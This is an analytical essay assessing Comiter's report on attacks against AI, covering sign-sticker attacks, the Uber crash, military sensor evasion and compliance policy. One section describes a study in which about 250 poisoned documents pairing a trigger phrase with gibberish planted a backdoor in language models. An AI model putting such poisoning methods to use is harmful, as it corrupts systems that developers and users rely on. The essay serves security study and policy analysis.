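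*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of such attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tested, but one worked every time against one car's stop-sign recognition. One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from such a system has to fool it for the car's whole approach, because a single correct reading will be stored. The same memory could help an attacker who wants to plant a fake sign, since the system may only have to misread it once.

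Even an attack that works may not be worth the trouble if a simpler one would do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observe that a vandal could cover a road sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind sometimes blows signs down.

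Stickers do have some advantages. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny. This would matter to someone preparing many intersections at once, as in Comiter's scenario. But the stickers would also have to work on many makes of car, and the commercial tests suggest that the published attacks don't.

### What the Uber car detected in Tempe

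Comiter wrote that the AI in Uber's car "failed to detect a human in the road", but evidence against this had been public for more than a year. In May 2018, two months after the fatal crash, Fortune (2018) reported a preliminary finding that the car's radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) had registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact.

According to the final report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published after Comiter's, the car detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched back and forth several times. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software ignored its earlier record of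 her movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid false alarms. After that, it did not brake hard, because Uber had not designed it to do so when a collision was unavoidable. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash.

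Comiter is right that the software misinterpreted its sensor data, and an attacker would try to cause the same kind of error. But the crash is poor evidence that fooling a model is enough to kill someone, because Uber's design choices and the operator's inattention also contributed. Investigators explained the failure in detail from the car's records, so such an accident need not be as mysterious as he suggests.

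The NTSB report also describes a feature that would make an attack by Comiter's terrorist harder. Uber's cars drove themselves only on routes that the company had mapped in advance, and the maps included road signs, so a stop sign with tape on it would still have been on the map.

### How many documents can poison a language model?

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) published evidence that a few malicious documents can affect a large language model, even though it learns from a vast amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). They added 100, 250 or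 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

The aim was to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not do this reliably, but 250 did at every model size tested. The largest model used more than 20 times as much training text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's text.

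This supports Comiter's claim about practicality better than the stop sign does, because one person could easily write 250 web pages. The attacker would still have to get those pages into a developer's training data. Gibberish is also fairly harmless, and the study did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model something more dangerous, such as inserting security flaws into code. It also did not test models as large as today's leading ones.

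### Hiding from military sensors

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could hide something valuable from US forces. (Lohn, who was gloomy about defences in a primer for policymakers, was a co-author.) In their scenario, US forces search with cameras, imaging radar and equipment that intercepts signals. AI systems analyse and combine the results, and people review the findings.

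Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple image classifier to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the model's design, and had to build a substitute model, cut it to 18%. When the team blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an enemy with different sensors, the attack still cut accuracy to 20%. They caution that results will vary from model to model. If these results are typical, Comiter worries too much about enemies stealing military datasets to prepare input attacks, since enemies could do almost as well without the data.

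These attacks changed the image files directly. An enemy would have to break into a US network to do that in a war, and could then use that access to launch more destructive attacks. The RAND team therefore assumed that the enemy would have to alter the object itself, for example with paint or stickers, and would also have to deal with the radar and signal sensors. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that conventional methods are often cheaper and more effective. They did not study decoys, which could waste the time of the people who review the AI's findings.

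Zhang and colleagues add that once US forces discover an attack, engineers can often easily update the model to resist it. Comiter's point about rare use is a good reply, because an enemy who saves an attack for the decisive moment gives engineers no earlier use to learn from. RAND itself estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, which may be too late.

Ordinary hacking may threaten these systems more than specially designed inputs do. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker with access to a system's computers will often find conventional cyberattacks on its AI components more practical than mathematical attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and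 probably most, attacks on AI. Comiter accepts that conventional security makes some AI attacks harder, but his statement that "a robust IT department and 90-letter passwords won't save the day" could lead readers to undervalue it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Content filters have the longest record of real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues describe how, by 2018, people who illegally streamed films and sports were cropping the picture or re-filming a screen so that copyright software would not recognise it. Spammers were drawing advertisements as images to get past email filters. These changes are obvious, but people watching a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could beat only with an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Comiter was right that people would attack filters, but attackers did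 not need the imperceptible changes he emphasises.

People have also attacked commercial systems with simple methods. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese prosecutors had charged two people with fooling a government face-recognition check to issue fake tax invoices. They had animated photographs of other people's faces and fed the videos to the system through modified phones. This was a government system, but Comiter discusses similar identity checks under commercial AI. Attackers have also used prompt injection against real language-model applications, though Coker described the number of incidents as limited in 2026.

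The military evidence is less clear. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. The following year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings can confuse image-recognition models. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that the tyres were meant to do this, or that they protected any aircraft.

Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks and pointed lasers at cameras to avoid identification, which is the kind of protection Comiter defends for civil society. But a mask hides a face from people as well as software, so the protests don't show that patterned glasses would work against facial recognition.

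The evidence that Comiter's patterned glasses can fool police face recognition still comes from the laboratory, and there is no well-known case of a suspect using them to escape. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for cars, because a camera that fails to recognise a suspect leaves no crash to investigate.

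## AI security compliance, suitability tests and what policymakers did

Comiter wants organisations to prepare for attacks before they start using AI, because nobody can fully repair a vulnerable model and a successful attack may go unnoticed. In the Belfer Center report, he proposes "AI security compliance" programs to make attacks harder and to limit the damage from those that succeed. He divides the requirements into planning, implementation and mitigation stages, and expects each industry or regulator to adapt them.

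### Five questions before building a system

The planning stage begins with an AI suitability test, in which an organisation answers five questions:

- **Value:** What economic or social benefit will the system bring?
- **Ease of attack:** How easily could an adversary attack it? A system is more exposed if its training data is public or easy to imitate.
- **Damage:** What harm would an attack do, and how likely is one?
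- **Opportunity cost:** What would people lose if the organisation did not build the system?
- **Alternatives:** Could something other than AI do a similar job at a similar cost?

A suitability test leads to a decision about how much AI to use, from full autonomy, through various degrees of human oversight, to no AI. Comiter also wants organisations to test the systems they already run and take some of the most vulnerable offline until those systems are updated.

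He does not explain how to weigh the five answers, and the questions overlap. Value, opportunity cost and alternatives all bear on how much better the AI system is than the next best option. Ease of attack affects how likely an attack is, which he counts again under damage. A simpler version of the test would be to use AI only if

V − p × D > A

where V is the value of the system when it works, p is the chance of a successful attack, D is the harm such an attack would do, and A is the value of the best alternative. Few organisations could put reliable numbers on these, least of all on p. But the formula makes clear that a system can be easy to attack and still pass, if an attack would do little harm or the alternatives are poor.

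### The extremist-content filter

One of Comiter's two examples is a social network's filters for extremist material, which he considers valuable but vulnerable. He thinks they pass the suitability test because AI is perhaps the only technique that can check so many uploads, and because an attack would at worst make the filters useless, which is "no worse than not deploying them in the first place".

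That premise holds only if the company would otherwise have done nothing. For example, human reviewers might catch 20 of every 100 extremist videos. If the company replaces them with a filter that catches 90, and an attacker then defeats the filter completely, the company catches none and would have done better keeping the reviewers.

An attacker could also poison the filter's training data to make it delete a political opponent's posts, a risk that would not exist without the filter. Lohn describes a similar but accidental error, in which Twitter's software for finding misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged one about "strong AI", apparently because it contained the word "oxygen".

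Comiter's conclusion is still reasonable. After the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company removed the remaining 300,000 by other means. A filter that blocks most uploads is worth having even if some people evade it, but the company needs enough reviewers to cope when the filter fails. Comiter asks for regular manual audits and for plans to add human review after an attack.

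Comiter is inconsistent about content filters. In the suitability test, he says that an attack on one would do little collateral damage, but he later lists them among the high-risk private uses for which compliance should be mandatory. Both could be true if "damage" is measured in different ways, because a failed filter may add little harm compared with having no filter, even though the material it lets through does a lot of harm. A regulator would have to specify which kind of harm it was measuring.

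### The classifier of enemy aircraft

Comiter's other example is a military system that identifies an adversary's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the country collects the training data itself, encrypts it and detects every intruder, the adversary can build a similar dataset from its own aircraft and use it to develop an attack. Comiter concludes that if officials judge the system easy to attack, AI may not suit the task.

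Comiter stops after one of his five questions, although the content filter passed despite also being easy to attack. The aircraft classifier differs mainly in the damage an attack could do, since mistaking a bomber for a harmless plane could kill many people. That damage depends on how the military uses the classifier. An operator who checks its output against other sensors may catch the error, but a weapon that fires or holds fire based on that output alone would not. The full test might therefore allow the first use and reject the second, which fits Comiter's preference for military AI that assists people without replacing them.

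### Protecting data and models

The planning stage also covers data. Before using a dataset, an organisation should ask:

- whether an adversary could have manipulated what it recorded
- whether the adversary knew about the collection
- how staff prepared the data
- what errors it contains
- what is missing from it.

Depending on the answers, the organisation may have to discard suspect records, repeat the preparation or collect more data. Comiter also wants organisations to keep the data behind critical systems private by default, with written reasons for any exception. He acknowledges that this conflicts with a federal research strategy that called for agencies to share data openly, and with the Defense Department's plans to reuse expensive datasets.

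In the implementation stage, organisations protect their datasets, models and technical details as carefully as they protect passwords. They encrypt the files, control who can open them and watch for intruders. A model is harder to protect when it is inside a product. An attacker can buy a self-driving car and try to extract the model from its computer, so manufacturers have to protect the model from the car's owner.

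Organisations should also watch for people who use legitimate access to prepare an attack. Comiter's example is a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user could be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that gets through. Monitoring may catch a careless attacker, but a careful one could spread the attempts over many accounts. An attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model may not need to query the real system.

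Secrecy offers limited protection against input attacks. In the aircraft example, the data was perfectly secure, but the adversary did not need it. Secrecy and access controls are more useful against poisoning, because the attacker often has to alter a stored dataset or replace a model file.

### Planning for successful attacks

In the mitigation stage, organisations write response plans for the attacks they consider most likely. A social network might plan to add human reviewers. Police might treat an altered road sign like a broken traffic light and send an officer at once. Officers would need training to recognise that apparent graffiti could be an attack.

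Comiter also asks organisations to map which of their systems share datasets, models or other components. If a dataset turns out to be corrupt, administrators can then see immediately which systems depend on it. This may be his most practical proposal, since it requires no advance in AI research. It was still needed several years later, when Musser and colleagues, reporting on a 2022 workshop, noted that there was no standard way to track AI datasets and models and their vulnerabilities.

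### Who would comply, and who would enforce it

Comiter would make compliance mandatory for government agencies that use AI and for companies that sell it to them. An agency could apply for a waiver if an attack would have no effect. Private companies would have to comply if an attack on their systems could seriously harm society or public safety, as with self-driving cars. Compliance would be optional for everyone else, to avoid slowing innovation.

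Comiter assigned enforcement mostly to existing bodies. The Department of Justice could make compliance a condition of grants to police forces, and the Department of Transportation could cover self-driving cars. The Federal Trade Commission could cover other consumer products, and Congress could legislate for social networks. He chose the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for the military because it already had central control over significant AI projects. The Pentagon absorbed that center into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

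Comiter expects companies to make reasonable efforts to prevent attacks, not to stop every one. If an attack succeeds, regulators could be more lenient with a company that had carried out a suitability test in good faith. This would give companies a reason to look for problems they may otherwise prefer not to know about. Musser and colleagues warn that some organisations avoid learning about vulnerabilities in their AI systems.

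This arrangement is weak because a company would be assessing itself. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security rules in US industries including health care, nuclear power and defence, and found that self-assessment alone did not ensure compliance. When health regulators began auditing organisations that had been assessing their own protection of patient records, they found widespread violations. The Pentagon had also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but in 2019 auditors found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

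Comiter mentions audits only briefly and leaves penalties to the regulators. On this evidence, a company should earn leniency only if an outsider has checked its work. Such checks would take staff that regulators may not have. US health regulators oversee more than a million organisations, but their investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60.

### The payment-card model

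Comiter modelled his compliance program on the payment card industry's data security standard, which covers merchants, banks and payment processors. An industry council maintains the standard, which has 12 main requirements. Mitch and colleagues explain that such detailed rules suit this industry because its members handle similar data in similar ways. A business that cannot meet a requirement as written may use another measure if it can show that it achieves the same objective.

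AI users have much less in common than the businesses covered by the payment card standard. A police force running face recognition and a carmaker building a vision system need different defences, so Comiter wants regulators to tailor the rules. More tailoring makes the program less like the card standard and requires each regulator to know more about AI.

Card security assessors can often test for known flaws with known repairs. Even so, researchers found that some compliance scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, and that businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Assessing an AI model is harder, because a model that passes every available test may still fail against a new attack.

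### The costs Comiter admits

AI security can conflict with openness. Researchers often check whether an AI system is fair by examining its data and model, but publishing these also helps attackers. Comiter gives the example of software that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. This software needs to be both fair and secure. He suggests letting a trusted third party audit such systems rather than publishing everything about them.

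Some forms of openness reduce security only slightly. Most participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe thought that people should generally know when an AI system is involved in a high-risk decision about them. Many also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as those between security and fairness, though not every vulnerability. A court can tell a defendant that software scored him without revealing the model. Openness and security still conflict for independent researchers, who need the model or its data to find bias that an official auditor missed.

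Another drawback is that rules are hard to write for both tiny startups and the largest corporations. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies, particularly those with fewer than 50 employees, find that security rules keep them out of federal contracting. Comiter would let regulators adjust the requirements and concentrate on the most dangerous uses.

Comiter also predicts that companies will deny that they belong in the high-risk group. Experts define "high-risk" differently. Comiter judges risk by the consequences of an attack, while Musser and colleagues use the term for systems that influence socially sensitive decisions, such as those about housing, credit or employment. One proposal by Mitch and colleagues sorts developers by how much computation they use to train a model. A small model that classifies enemy aircraft would be high-risk by Comiter's measure but would probably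 fall in that proposal's lowest tier.

Musser and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The workshop's participants did not think AI vulnerabilities were different enough to justify separate security processes, and the report recommends extending existing cybersecurity law instead of regulating AI security on its own. Comiter says existing tools cannot solve the problem, yet much of his program uses familiar ones, such as encryption, intrusion detection and response plans, and he would also rely on existing regulators. The suitability test is his most distinctive proposal, and an agency could add it to ordinary security rules without creating a separate program.

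### Did policymakers use the report?

There is little public evidence that policymakers acted on Comiter's report. The Boston Global Forum published a favourable comment by Christo Wilson within weeks, but that was one academic's opinion. Lohn's primer appeared 16 months after the report and made a similar case to policymakers, who he said must decide when the risks of using machine learning are too great. None of its 25 endnotes cites Comiter. Mitch and colleagues propose compliance programs for AI developers, but their reference list does not include him either.

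Similar ideas are weak evidence that one writer in this field influenced another, because so many drew on the same research. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig 2019), a German think-tank paper, came out two months after Comiter's report. Like Comiter, Herpig used the example of glasses that fool face recognition and wanted governments to begin with uses that affect national security. He proposed that people approve certain machine decisions before anyone acts on them.

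In 2018, a year before Comiter's report, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it. A chapter of the commission's final report, summarised in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, warned that the government was not prepared to defend the country in the coming AI era. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security*, more than 19 of the commission's recommendations went into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021.

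The commission also discussed evasion and data poisoning. Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey quoted it on these attacks when they announced their 2021 working paper on policy responses to attacks on AI. OODA Loop excerpted the announcement in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The quotation links their paper to the commission, but it does not show that either drew on Comiter's work.

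### Later rules

Governments have since adopted measures that deal with parts of the same problem. The table compares them with Comiter's proposal.

| Measure | Who it covers | Mandatory? | Decision on whether to use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter's proposal (2019) | Government users, their suppliers and high-risk private users | Yes, but optional for other companies | Yes, through the suitability test |
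| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No, though another article bans some uses |
| UK AI cyber security code (2025) | Developers and operators of AI systems | No | Yes, in a brief form |
| US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, AI security provisions | The Defense Department and its AI contractors | Yes, through department policy and contracts | No |
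| US testing agreements with AI developers | Developers that agree to take part | No | No |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal response to the attacks Comiter described. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. But it does not directly cover three of Comiter's main examples, because the Act excludes military systems, leaves cars largely to separate vehicle laws and does not list content filters as high-risk. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

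The British code comes closest to the suitability test. Under the code, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system should document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and how it would reduce them. The code is voluntary and has no equivalent of Comiter's questions about opportunity cost and non-AI alternatives.

The American defense act resembles Comiter's plan to make security a condition of selling AI to the government, but it covers only the military. Other American measures are voluntary. According to Mitch and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates the risks of models whose developers cooperate. In March 2026 the center was also receiving advice from the public on AI agents, which can act for their users. In its submission, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026),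 the Washington think tank FDD warned the government against deploying agents without considering their dangers.

### RAND's models for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues outline three possible compliance programs for developers of advanced AI and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings below are theirs. Each approach resembles a different part of Comiter's design.

| RAND's approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry | Closest part of Comiter's design |
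|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Mandatory compliance for high-risk private uses |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Compliance as a condition of selling to government |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Low | The payment-card standard |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Optional compliance for lower-risk uses |

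These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to establish which kinds of program work best.

Their strictest model fills in much of what Comiter left open. Congress would create a regulator to inspect developers and have government teams try to break into the riskiest developers' systems. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. Fines might start at $100,000 for delayed reports and at $10 million for the worst failures, plus daily penalties until the company fixed the problem. The regulator could also stop a company from training or releasing advanced models.

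RAND's programs, however, apply to the companies that build advanced models, and aim mainly to prevent theft, tampering and misuse. Comiter is at least as concerned with the organisations that use AI. Under RAND's strictest program, a developer with excellent security could still sell a system to a police force that had a safer way to do the same job. Comiter's test would require the police force to consider that alternative first.
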